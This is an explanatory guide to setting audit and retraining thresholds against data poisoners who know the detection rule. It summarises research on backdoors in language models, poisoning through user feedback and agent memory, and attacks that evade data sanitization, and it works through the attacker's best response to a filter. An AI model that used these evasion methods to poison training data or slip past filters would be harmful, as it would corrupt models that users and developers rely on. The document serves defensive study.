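# How to set verification and retraining triggers against strategic data poisoners

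## Poisoned data, detection scores and costly checks

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the resulting model serves an attacker. The attacker may want the model to misbehave when a certain phrase appears, repeat a false claim, recommend a product, or just work badly. Anyone who trains a model on other people's data runs this risk, and hardly anyone can examine all of that data closely. Defenders therefore tend to work in two stages. First, a program that takes little compute gives each batch of data an anomaly score, which is higher when the batch looks less like clean data. If the score crosses a threshold, the defender then starts a manual audit, a full retraining of the model, or some other costly action. A rule that starts a costly action when a measured quantity crosses a threshold is called a trigger.

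Setting a trigger is an ordinary statistical problem when bad data turn up by accident. It is harder when the data come from an attacker who knows the rule, because the attacker can weaken the poison until its detection score falls below the threshold, or set off the trigger on purpose to use up the defender's time and money.

### How poison reaches a model

Developers of language models collect most of their text from public web pages, many of which let strangers post on them. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often an attacker's comments would reach the training data. They scanned 181,857 pages from a large public crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then simulated planting comments, without posting anything on live sites. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived the step that strips a page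 down to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages that carried them passed the filters that developers run before training. Multiplied together, these figures give an attacker about a 0.13% chance per page tried of getting a comment into the training data. Planting 250 poisoned documents would therefore take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. The same calculation ruled out web advertisements as a route, because their content does not appear in the text that crawlers extract.

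An attacker can sometimes control the whole page. Some image datasets are lists of links, so whoever owns a linked address when the trainer downloads the data decides what the trainer gets. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites earlier work that put the price of poisoning 0.01% of one such dataset, LAION-400M, at about $60.

Developers also take data directly from people, such as contractors who write model answers, customers who upload records, and volunteers who label images. An attacker here is a contributor with an account, so the defender knows which account sent each batch. Scraped pages lack this information.

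User feedback is a less obvious route for poisoning, since many developers periodically retrain their models on users' upvotes and downvotes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found, in experiments on two models of about 7 billion parameters, that a single simulated user who could only prompt and vote could get a model to assert invented facts to all users. Developers had regarded this kind of retraining as fairly safe because they expected the votes of many honest users to outweigh those of one malicious user. The attack took only a few hundred interactions and hardly changed the model's general abilities, so a routine quality test would have missed it.

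Attacks on an agent's memory fit the definition of poisoning only loosely, because the model itself stays the same. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a mail account, may keep notes between sessions. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for these attacks, models a document that the agent reads in one session, stores in its notes, and retrieves in later sessions with no further effort by the attacker. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out that one successful entry is enough, and that the agent later treats it as trusted knowledge. They add that there is typically no check between the agent's decision to store something and the moment it does so. Their attacks succeeded about half the time on the two agents they tested.

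It is less clear how much of this happens outside laboratories. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* quotes a threat analyst who says that security researchers are still the main people demonstrating memory poisoning. Companies already use milder versions for marketing. According to IT Pro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, Microsoft examined links in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, meant to make AI assistants remember a brand favourably. ExecutiveGov, a trade site on US government contracting, reports that researchers accuse the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, of trying to steer AI models, and that popular chatbots were later found to cite its pages. These citations are weak evidence of poisoned training data, because a chatbot with live search can cite pages that were not in its training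 data.

### Cheap scores, costly actions

A model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, trains on about 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) under a common rule of thumb. A person reading 250 words a minute, at three quarters of a word per token, would need about 13 million hours, or 6,500 working years, to read them all. Defenders therefore ration verification, which means any costly check that determines whether data are sound more reliably than the detection score does. Verification capacity is the number of verifications a defender can carry out in a period.

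Scores that take little compute, by contrast, can run on every document. In the filtering process that Graf and colleagues reproduced, a small classifier scores each document's quality and keeps those above a threshold set for their topic. A high score is good here, unlike a high anomaly score. About half of the pages that reached this filter passed it. Because the score measures the quality of prose, it will let through poison in decent prose. Neither this filter nor the earlier ones did much against poison in particular. Pages with planted comments survived the whole chain 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with ordinary comments, which the researchers did not regard as a significant effect.

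A detection score can also cause a false alarm, where clean data from an honest contributor sets off a trigger. Each false alarm uses as many resources as a justified one, and the amount depends on the action it triggers.

| Action | What the defender does | What it consumes |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Examines a batch by hand, or with a slow and thorough test, and decides whether it is sound | Hours of skilled staff; delay for the batch |
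| Re-labelling | Has new people label the examples again and replaces the old labels | Annotators' hours, in proportion to the number of examples |
| Quarantine | Keeps a batch out of training until someone has decided about it | Storage, and whatever the model would have learned from the batch if it is clean |
| Rollback | Restores an earlier copy of the model or of an agent's memory | Saved copies, and every good update made since the copy |
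| Retraining | Trains the model again without the suspect data | Computing time, calendar time, and a new round of testing |

The first three actions deal with data before the model learns from them, and their cost grows with the number of batches. Rollback and retraining deal with a model that has already learned from poisoned data, and a single false alarm can cost as much as the original training run. Graf and colleagues mention that poison in pretraining data, the first and largest body of text that a language model learns from, might require retraining from scratch. The actions also differ in what they can fix. Re-labelling does nothing if the labels are right and the poison is in the text. Quarantine only postpones the decision, so a defender who quarantines freely needs to audit the quarantined data later.

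All five take less work when the defender keeps good records. A defender who knows which contributor sent which data, and when, can audit one sender's batches and choose the right copy to roll back to. ExecutiveGov reports that a 2025 information sheet by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner bodies recommends checking where data came from when it is collected. One of the specialists IT Pro interviewed wants every item in an assistant's memory to carry its source and date.

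### The 250-document study

In October 2025, a group from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported experiments in which an attacker needed a nearly constant number of poisoned samples, regardless of the size of the training dataset, at least for one type of attack (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Until recently, most researchers thought an attacker had to poison a certain share of the training data, for example 0.1%, which would make large models safer because 0.1% of a huge dataset is a huge amount of text to plant.

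The study examined backdoors, which let a model behave normally until a certain phrase appears in its input and then make it do what the attacker wants. The literature calls this phrase a trigger, but this section calls it a "code phrase" to avoid confusion with a rule that starts an audit. In the main experiment the code phrase was meant to make the model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, the code phrase, and several hundred random tokens.

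The group trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of text. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. They measured success by perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is, token by token, and is very high for gibberish. They counted a backdoor as working if perplexity rose by more than 50 when the code phrase appeared.

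The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents. It worked at every size with 250, with rises above 200 by the end of training, and also worked with 500. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model. The results were much the same even though these shares differed by a factor of more than 20.

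Smaller experiments gave similar results. The group took a half-trained public model of 6.9 billion parameters and trained it to switch from English to German after the code phrase. At poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%, success depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on and hardly on the rate. The group also ran the German test in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a trained model with a much smaller dataset. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, and in all three cases the backdoor's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

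This is a problem for a trigger based on the poisoned share of the data. Even if a defender could estimate that share perfectly, an alarm set at 0.001% would catch the attack on the smallest model and miss the equally effective attack on the largest. An attacker on the largest model could plant about 1,550 documents, six times as many as the study needed, before the alarm went off. A rule meant to protect models of different sizes against this attack has to count poisoned documents, and it has to detect about 250 of them however large the dataset is.

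The 250 poisoned documents are hard to find. If ordinary documents were as long on average as the poisoned ones (1,680 tokens), the largest dataset would contain about 155 million documents. A defender who checked documents at random would have to check some 430,000 for an even chance of finding a poisoned one. A detection score with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would flag about 155,000 clean documents along with the 250 poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues warn that a search for anomalies may produce false positives, because anomalies are common in real data.

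ExecutiveGov writes that 250 documents suffice to poison a language model "of any size", but the largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters. The researchers say they explored "a narrow subset of backdoors". Producing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours that do little harm, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The group also did not show that these backdoors survive the safety training that follows pretraining. When they imitated that stage on the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the success rate fell almost to zero. Anthropic adds that the number of documents seldom limited attackers, who had more difficulty getting any chosen page into a training set.

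The poisoned share of training data still matters for damage other than backdoors. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied how much worse a model becomes at ordinary text as random poison takes up more of its training data. They trained pairs of models, identical except for the poison, and found that the loss of quality is roughly proportional to ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and a is an exponent that changes with model size and length of training. They prove that if the training objective depends smoothly on the share, a should normally be 2, so that a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which standard smooth models cannot explain. A defender worried about general decay can therefore reason in shares, provided the exponent comes from measurements on a comparable model,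 but needs a count of poisoned samples to defend against backdoors.

### A worked example

In this example, an invented company receives 100 batches of data a day, each from one contributor, and on average one is poisoned. A program gives every batch an anomaly score. The scores of clean batches follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The attacker chooses the strength of the poison, m, anywhere from 0 to 3. Strength is how far the attacker pushes the data. A batch with poison of strength m has an anomaly score with mean m and the same standard deviation of 1. If the company accepts the batch, it loses $7,000 × m and the attacker gains the same amount. An audit costs $1,000 and always finds the poison. The company then discards the batch, and the attacker gains nothing. The company's staff can do six audits a day.

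Auditing every batch would cost $100,000 a day and prevent at most $21,000 of damage on average, and the staff don't have time to do it. Auditing a random batch costs $1,000 and prevents at most $210 of damage on average, because only one batch in 100 is poisoned. Audits are worth the cost only if the score can identify batches that are likely enough to be poisoned.

Take a threshold of 2, purely for illustration.

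| Strength m | Damage if accepted | Chance that the score exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | $0 | 2.3% |
| 1 | $7,000 | 15.9% |
| 2 | $14,000 | 50.0% |
| 3 | $21,000 | 84.1% |

An average day has 99 clean batches, and this threshold falsely flags a little over two of them, well within the capacity of six audits. It catches most of the strongest poison but misses most of the weak poison. Lowering the threshold to 1 would catch far more poison, but it would also flag nearly 16 clean batches a day, and the company could audit only a fraction of them.

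### Terms from game theory

The best threshold depends on the attacker's behavior, which in turn depends on the threshold. A small example introduces the game theory terms for this kind of situation. Suppose the company has one audit left for the day and two batches, A and B, with identical scores. One attacker controls both accounts but can poison only one batch, either A at strength 2 or B at strength 1. The table shows the attacker's gain, which is also the company's loss. It omits the $1,000 audit cost because the company pays it in every case.

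| | Attacker poisons A | Attacker poisons B |
|---|---|---|
| Company audits A | $0 | $7,000 |
| Company audits B | $14,000 | $0 |

A player's best response is the action that gives them the best outcome, given what the other player does. If the company audits A, the attacker's best response is to poison B. The company's best response to that is to audit B. The attacker would then rather poison A, which leads the company back to auditing A, and the cycle repeats.

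A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. No cell of the table is an equilibrium, because in each one a player would gain by switching. There is an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where the players choose among their actions at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the company audits A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. Poisoning A then brings the attacker an average of 1/3 × $14,000, or about $4,667, and poisoning B brings 2/3 × $7,000, the same amount, so the attacker has no reason to prefer either. If the attacker poisons A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3, the company also loses about $4,667 on average whichever batch it audits. The attacker poisons the less valuable batch more often because the company audits the other one more often.

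In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy first, and the other observes it and responds. A company that announced it would always audit A would lose $7,000, and one that announced it would always audit B would lose $14,000. If it instead announced that it would audit A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, it would lose only $4,667, as long as the attacker could not find out which batch the draw had picked. In this table, committing first gives the company the same result as the Nash equilibrium, because whatever one side gains the other loses. This is no longer true when the cost of audits varies with the strategy, and the defender can then do better by committing first.

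The Stackelberg order, in which the defender moves first, suits triggers fairly well. A trigger is a standing rule, in force before the data arrive, and attackers have ways of learning it. Graf and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who can run the publicly released filtering tools on a text before planting it. Anthropic describes the opposite order and calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", since the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples before the defender inspects the data. Both descriptions are right, because the defender sets the rule before the attacker chooses the poison and inspects the data afterward. But inspecting last helps the defender less if the inspection only applies a rule that the attacker has already tested the poison against.

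## Modelling an attacker who knows the rule

Before choosing a threshold, a defender has to write down what the attacker wants, knows and can afford. Game theorists express what a player wants as a payoff function, a formula that gives a number for each outcome. In the worked example, the attacker gains $7,000 × m when the company accepts a batch with poison of strength m, and nothing when an audit finds the poison. Suppose the company audits every batch that scores above a threshold t. A poisoned batch then escapes with probability Φ(t − m), where Φ is the normal distribution function: Φ(x) is the chance that a random draw from the standard bell curve falls below x. The attacker's expected gain per batch is

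$7,000 × m × Φ(t − m).

This formula describes an attacker who cares only about damage, knows t, and loses nothing when the company finds the poison. Real attackers differ on all of these points, and the best threshold against one may work poorly against another.

### What the attacker wants

An attacker who wants general damage tries to make the model worse for all its users. The attacker's gain grows with the amount of poison that gets through, as in the formula, though not always linearly. Routine tests can miss the damage if it affects only one subject. AIhub's *What is AI poisoning?* (2025) describes a study in which researchers replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in a popular dataset with medical misinformation. The poisoned models were more likely to spread harmful medical errors, yet they scored as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks.

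The attacker's payoff from a targeted backdoor is a step function, because the backdoor either works or doesn't. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents failed to produce a backdoor and 250 were enough. A filter that removes half of the poison doesn't halve the damage, because the attacker can plant 500 documents and get 250 through. The filter helps only if the attacker can't plant the extra documents, so a defender worried about backdoors needs an estimate of how many the attacker can plant.

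Some attackers want the score to cross the threshold because this forces the defender to spend resources on audits, retraining or other actions. Their gain equals what the defender spends. In the example, poison of strength 3 would cross the threshold 84% of the time, but a harmless batch that looks odd could work just as well. A defender who assumes that every attacker is trying to avoid detection could mistake a run of easy catches for success.

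Protesters poison data to make a point or obstruct a technology they object to. Poison Fountain, a campaign that became public in January 2026, asks website operators to add links that lead AI companies' crawlers to poisoned data. Futurism describes its aim as sabotaging AI models through their training data. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) mentions another aim, drawing attention to how vulnerable the models are. The claim that the campaign's members work for major US AI companies comes from an anonymous source who, according to The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, works for a large US technology company involved in AI.

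The Register also reports that Anthropic's 250-document study of October 2025 inspired the campaign, and loosely summarises the study as showing that a few malicious documents are enough to degrade a model's quality. The study planted backdoors, whereas general damage depends on the poisoned share of the data, which 250 documents would hardly change.

Even if its premise is weak, the campaign shows how a defender can misjudge an attacker's payoff. If the organisers want attention, a company that finds their poison and announces it gives them part of what they want. A website operator who adds a link has no contributor's account or pay to lose, and may be happy if crawlers stay away afterwards. Blocking one site also does little about the others. So penalties that would deter a paid contributor are unlikely to work here.

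### The best response to a threshold of 2

With the same illustrative threshold of 2, an attacker who ignores the rule uses the strongest poison available, m = 3. The batch escapes with probability Φ(2 − 3) = Φ(−1), or 15.9%, and would then do $21,000 of damage, so the expected damage is about $3,300. An attacker who knows the rule chooses the strength m that maximizes m × Φ(2 − m).

| Strength m | Chance of escaping the audit | Damage if accepted | Expected damage |
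|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | $7,000 | $5,900 |
| 1.5 | 69.1% | $10,500 | $7,300 |
| 1.7 | 61.8% | $11,900 | $7,400 |
| 2 | 50.0% | $14,000 | $7,000 |
| 2.5 | 30.9% | $17,500 | $5,400 |
| 3 | 15.9% | $21,000 | $3,300 |

Calculus gives the exact peak. A slightly stronger poison does more damage when it escapes, which raises the expected gain at a rate of Φ(2 − m). It also escapes less often, which lowers the gain at a rate of m × φ(2 − m), where φ is the height of the bell curve at that point. At the peak these two effects cancel, so

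m = Φ(2 − m) / φ(2 − m).

The right-hand side is 1.78 when m is 1.6 and 1.62 when m is 1.7, so the two sides are equal when m is about 1.67. With m rounded to 1.7, the company audits the batch 38% of the time and loses about $7,400 on average.

The attacker more than doubles the expected damage by using weaker poison. A company that tested its trigger only on the strongest poison would expect to catch about five attacks in six but would catch fewer than two in five. The upper limit of 3 on strength also no longer matters, because an attacker who knows the rule would choose a lower strength.

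### Knowledge, retries and accounts

Keeping the threshold secret helps the company little in the example, because the expected damage is nearly flat around its peak. Any strength from 1.3 to 2.1 produces over 90% of the maximum. An attacker who wrongly believes the threshold is 1 or 3, and chooses the best strength for that belief, still does over $6,000 of expected damage. Secrecy therefore saves the company less than a fifth of its loss, even when the attacker's guess is off by a full standard deviation. An attacker who can submit several batches and see which ones the company accepts will usually guess better than that.

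Whether the attacker can run the scoring program matters much more. Scores vary between batches of the same strength, so an attacker with a copy of the program could keep preparing drafts at full strength, score each one privately, and submit the first that scores below 2. At strength 3, about one draft in six does, so the attack takes six or seven drafts on average and does $21,000 of damage without risking an audit. This works only if the variation comes from features of the batch that the attacker can change without weakening the poison, such as the harmless text around it. Graf and colleagues assume roughly this kind of attacker. The worked example assumes a less capable one, who knows the threshold but cannot score drafts.

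The formula also leaves out what the attacker loses when an audit finds the poison. Suppose the company then closes the account, and the attacker has only one account but plenty of time. If each batch escapes with probability p, the account gets an average of p / (1 − p) poisoned batches accepted before it is closed. At strength 1.7, that is 1.6 batches and about $19,000 of damage. The best strength for this attacker is about 0.5, which gets 14 batches accepted and does about $49,000 of damage. An attacker with a large supply of accounts would go back to strength 1.7 and use up an account every two or three batches. The number of accounts therefore affects how strong the poison is as well as how much of it arrives.

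A protester may even gain from the publicity of an audit. If that publicity is worth as much to them as $7,000 of damage, the best strength rises to about 2.1.

| Attacker | Best strength | Chance of an audit | Expected damage per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rule | 3 | 84% | $3,300 |
| Knows the threshold and wants only damage | 1.7 | 38% | $7,400 |
| Same, with one account and plenty of time | 0.5 | 7% | $3,300 |
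| Knows the threshold and welcomes publicity | 2.1 | 54% | $6,800 |
| Can score drafts before submitting | 3 | 0% | $21,000 |

These figures assume that the defender has the attacker's payoff right, which is hard to check in practice.

### Attacks on data sanitization

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang studied the same problem with real classifiers in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018). They examined data sanitization, in which a defender removes the most anomalous examples from a dataset and trains on the rest. This is in effect a trigger whose action is to discard data. Common versions of it defeated every existing attack they tried, but none of those attacks was explicitly designed to evade it.

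They built three attacks that did. The attacker could add poisoned examples amounting to 3% of the clean data, and the defender then discarded the most anomalous 5% of each class. The defender had a choice of five anomaly scores:

- the distance from an example to the centre of its class;
- the same distance, measured only along the line that joins the two class centres;
- how badly a model trained on all the data fits the example;
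- how far the example lies outside the main directions in which the data vary;
- the distance to the example's fifth-nearest neighbour.

The attacker did not know which score the defender would use, and so tried to evade all five at once.

Two ideas made this possible. The first was to put the poison in tight clusters. An example far from all the clean data gets a normal nearest-neighbour score if several copies of it sit close by, and a model is more likely to fit a cluster than a lone point. Koh and colleagues proved that, against some simple two-class models, copies of just two poisoned examples can achieve as much as many different ones, as long as the region that the filter accepts is fixed and convex (without dents or holes). A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can avoid this by adding a little random noise to each copy.

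Clusters of poisoned examples don't fool a score based on distance from the class centre, because 3% of the data can hardly move the centre. For such scores, the attacker solved an optimisation problem, maximising damage while keeping every poisoned example below the threshold. In the worked example, the attacker finds the best response by solving the same kind of problem, but accepts some risk of an audit.

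Even with the defences in place, the attacks raised the error rate of a spam filter trained on the Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and that of a classifier of IMDB film reviews from 12% to 29%. The slowest attack took 286 minutes to reach 17% error on the Enron data, and the fastest took 27 seconds.

The attacker's knowledge in these experiments included the clean training data, the test data and the training method. When Koh and colleagues withheld the test data, the strongest attack still raised the Enron error to 19.0%, compared with 23.7% when the attacker had it. A wrong guess about the training method mattered more for one of the defences. If the defender optimised the model differently, or used a different loss function (the measure of error that training minimises), the score based on how well a model fits each example blocked much of the damage, while the other four scores did not.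 This suggests that secrecy helps more when the score depends on details of the defender's model than when it depends only on the data.

The error rates are now mainly of historical interest. They come from linear classifiers, which are far simpler than modern neural networks, and the attacks did less well on two image datasets. Three years later, *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) tested a range of poisoning and backdoor attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the details of the test, and that existing methods may not carry over to realistic settings. This is a good reason to distrust any single success rate, including the ones above. It does not show that the defences work, since a filter tested only against attackers who ignored it has not been properly tested either.

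### Whether more damage means more risk of detection

The worked example assumes that stronger poison always has a higher score. If that held for every attack, a defender could limit the damage by lowering the threshold. Two more recent papers support versions of this assumption, one with experiments and the other with a proof.

In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) trained image classifiers on backdoored data, using a secret pattern on an image instead of a code phrase. They varied the number of poisoned images and measured how often the backdoor worked and how easily a detector could recognise the trained model as poisoned. The detector used a small set of images known to be clean. They express detectability as the probability that the detector scores a poisoned model above a clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

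The table gives their results for a simple attack that stamps a small patch on images. CIFAR-10 is a set of 50,000 small images, and ImageNet has more than a million larger ones. The last column converts the results into the terms of the worked example. The conversion assumes that clean and poisoned models have bell-shaped score distributions of equal width, and that the threshold lies two standard deviations above the clean average.

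| Dataset | Poisoned images | Backdoor works | Detectability | Caught at a threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 56% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 80% | 21% |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 57% | 4% |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 96% | 68% |

Damage and detectability rise together on both datasets, but this offers limited reassurance to a defender who relies on a trigger. Detectability is 80% for the CIFAR-10 models whose backdoors work almost perfectly, yet a threshold strict enough to keep false alarms at 2.3% would catch only about a fifth of them.

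The relationship also doesn't hold when the attacker changes methods. On ImageNet, an attack using patterns computed to mislead image classifiers worked 46% of the time with a detectability of only 55%. The patch attack had about the same detectability when it worked 3% of the time. (To get this result, the researchers repeated each of the 500 poisoned images 50 times in training, which a real attacker may not be able to do.) An attacker who can choose among methods will pick the one that does the most damage for a given detectability score, so a curve measured on one method can understate the damage that others would do at the same score.

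To counter this, Lukas and Kerschbaum add a second defence, which repairs the model by training it further on the trusted images and lowers accuracy by at most two percentage points. When the trusted images amounted to 2.5% of the training set, the repair cut the success rate of the hard-to-detect ImageNet attack from 46% to 2%. Poisoning more images made backdoors harder to remove but easier to detect, and they found no data poisoning attack that was both hard to detect and hard to remove. One attack they designed against their own defences splits the secret pattern into pieces. It survived the repair but was easy to detect. An attacker who controlled the whole training process could achieve both, but would have far more power than a data poisoner.

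This works only if the repair is routine, because it is needed for attacks that set off no alarm. It therefore supplements a trigger but cannot replace one. The evidence is also limited to a few attacks on image classifiers. On ImageNet, Lukas and Kerschbaum trained only a few models for each setting and started from clean models instead of training from scratch. They varied the number of poisoned images but did not systematically study the size or complexity of the patterns.

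*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) makes the much broader claim that a defender can always detect an attack that effectively poisons a dataset. Its test compares the suspect dataset with a reference dataset known to be clean.

1. For a given image and each possible label, the test computes how unusual that combination looks compared with the examples in a dataset. It keeps the labels that are not too unusual. With a cut-off of 5%, this set of plausible labels contains the right one at least 95% of the time, provided that the order of the examples carries no information (statisticians call such data exchangeable).
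2. The test does this once with the clean dataset and once with the suspect one. If the two are independent and both clean, both sets contain the right label at least 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, of the time. They can therefore fail to overlap at most 9.75% of the time.
3. If the attack is effective and the image carries the secret pattern, the clean dataset rules out the attacker's label, and the poisoned dataset rules out every other label. The two sets have nothing in common, and the test reports poison.

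The argument holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset, the share of poison that went undetected fell sharply once there was enough poison for the attack to work, as the theorem predicts.

Much of the result, however, follows from how Esfandiari and colleagues define "effective". They count an attack as effective on an image only if it makes the attacker's label the sole plausible one after the clean data had ruled that label out. From this definition, it follows almost immediately that the two sets don't overlap. An attack that merely makes the wrong answer more likely can still do harm, but the guarantee doesn't cover it. The test also exposes the attack only on images that carry the secret pattern. The researchers supplied 500 of these in their experiments, but a real defender would have to come across them in the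 incoming data.

The theorem covers labelled data with a fixed list of classes, and attacks that alter examples already in the dataset. It leaves out attacks that add new examples, although the researchers believe their test can detect some of those. This is a serious gap for the cases that worry people most, because planted web pages and contributors' batches are new data, and a language model's output is not a label from a short list. False alarms could also be a problem. If the company in the worked example ran one such test per batch with a 5% cut-off, the guarantee would allow nearly ten false alarms a day, but the staff can do only six audits.

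Neither paper shows that damage and detectability must rise together for every attack, and the results of the worked example depend heavily on how closely the two are linked. Suppose the attacker finds a method that does the same damage but raises the score by only half as much. The attacker's best response to a threshold of 2 is then to poison at full strength, m = 3, which gives an average score of 1.5. The company audits the batch 31% of the time, and its expected loss per poisoned batch nearly doubles, from $7,400 to about $14,500.

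## Choosing the threshold, fixed or random

If the attacker does not adapt, a short calculation gives the threshold that best balances missed poison against false alarms.

### The cost rule

Suppose that a batch with a given score is poisoned with probability p. An audit costs c and prevents damage D if the batch is poisoned, so on average it prevents p × D. It is worth doing when

p > c / D.

In the worked example, an attacker who ignores the rule uses strength 3 and threatens $21,000 of damage. The company should therefore audit a batch when the probability of poison exceeds $1,000 / $21,000, or 1/21. At the threshold, 20 audits in 21 find nothing, but auditing is still worth the money.

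To turn this probability into a threshold, the company starts from the odds of poison before it sees the score, which are 1 to 99. The score s multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common that score is among poisoned batches than among clean ones. For two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and means m and 0, the ratio is exp(ms − m²/2). A probability of 1/21 means odds of 1 to 20, so with m = 3 the threshold solves

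exp(3s − 4.5) / 99 = 1/20,

which gives s = 2.03. The illustrative threshold of 2 was therefore about right for this attacker. At 2.03 the company catches 83% of the poison. It spends about $2,900 a day on audits and loses about $3,500 to the poison it misses, for a total of $6,400.

The share of poisoned batches is usually the hardest input to estimate. If only one batch in 1,000 were poisoned, the threshold would rise to 2.8. Doubling the cost of an audit would raise it only to about 2.3.

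### The best committed threshold

An attacker who knows that the threshold is 2.03 lowers the strength to about 1.7, as the previous section showed. The company then catches 37% of the poison, and its daily cost rises from $6,400 to just under $10,000.

The company could instead work out the attacker's best response to each candidate threshold and commit to the one that minimizes its own total cost, given that response. The figures below are daily averages.

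| Threshold | Attacker's best strength | Audits | Cost of audits | Damage | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 7.1 | $7,100 | $5,300 | $12,400 |
| 1.75 | 1.5 | 4.4 | $4,400 | $6,300 | $10,700 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.6 | $2,600 | $7,400 | $10,000 |
| 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 | $2,100 | $7,800 | $9,900 |
| 2.25 | 1.8 | 1.5 | $1,500 | $8,500 | $10,000 |
| 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.9 | $900 | $9,700 | $10,600 |

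The best threshold is about 2.1. It saves about $50 a day compared with a threshold of 2, and about $20 compared with 2.03. The lowest threshold in the table isn't feasible, because it requires seven audits a day and the staff can do only six.

Moving the threshold helps so little because the attacker has moved to a poison strength at which the score separates poisoned batches from clean ones poorly. Their scores overlap far more at strength 1.7 than at strength 3. Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1.5 pushes the attacker down to strength 1.4 and reduces the damage by $2,100 a day, but it also adds $4,400 of audits because far more clean batches score between 1.5 and 2 than above 2. Raising it from 2 to 2.1 saves about $500 on audits but adds about $450 in damage, so the two effects nearly cancel.

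Other changes would save much more. If the score were twice as sensitive, so that poison of strength m scored 2m on average, the best threshold would be about 2.4 and the daily cost about $5,700. If an audit cost $200 instead of $1,000, the best threshold would be about 1.3 and the daily cost about $6,600, though the staff would have to do ten audits a day. A defender in this position should try to improve the score and make audits cheaper before fine-tuning the threshold.

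### Why a sharp filter has no fixed equilibrium

The worked example has a Nash equilibrium in fixed strategies: a threshold of 2.12 and an attack strength of 1.74 are best responses to each other. The company's cost there is only about $2 a day higher than with the best committed threshold. Committing first gains so little because the cost of auditing clean batches doesn't depend on what the attacker does and, apart from the $1,000 for auditing the poisoned batch, whatever one side gains the other loses.

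This equilibrium exists because scores vary at random, so a slightly stronger poison is only slightly more likely to cross the threshold. Many real filters instead have a sharp cutoff, because they use a fixed score that the attacker can calculate, such as an example's distance from the centre of the data.

Suppose instead that poison of strength m always scores exactly m, while clean batches vary as before. If the threshold is 2, the attacker chooses a strength just below 2. The company then does best to lower the threshold slightly and catch every poisoned batch, and the attacker does best to go slightly lower again. Each cut in the threshold adds false alarms. By the time it reaches about 1.4, it would be cheaper for the company to audit nothing and accept the damage. The attacker would then return to full strength, the company would start auditing again, and the cycle would repeat.

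Ou and Samavi (2019) analysed this problem in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, for a filter that deletes every training example beyond a certain radius from the centre of the data. In their model, poison that survives the filter does more damage the farther out it lies, and the defender loses accuracy by deleting genuine examples. They conclude that an equilibrium in fixed strategies is "very unlikely" to exist, because it requires the distance where poison starts to benefit the attacker to be exactly the distance where a tighter filter stops benefiting the defender.

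They then prove that a mixed-strategy equilibrium exists, in which the defender draws the radius at random from at least two radii. The damage done by poison placed just inside a radius, multiplied by the probability that this poison survives the draw, must be the same for every radius in the mix. If one radius gave the attacker less than the others, the attacker would place no poison there, and the defender could loosen the filter at that radius and keep more genuine data at no risk.

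Their algorithm for computing the defence uses this condition:

1. Choose how many radii to use and give them starting values.
2. Find the probabilities that make every radius equally attractive to the attacker.
3. Add the damage from poison placed inside the tightest radius, which always survives, to the average loss from deleting genuine examples.
4. Shift the radii in the direction that reduces this total, and repeat until it stops falling.

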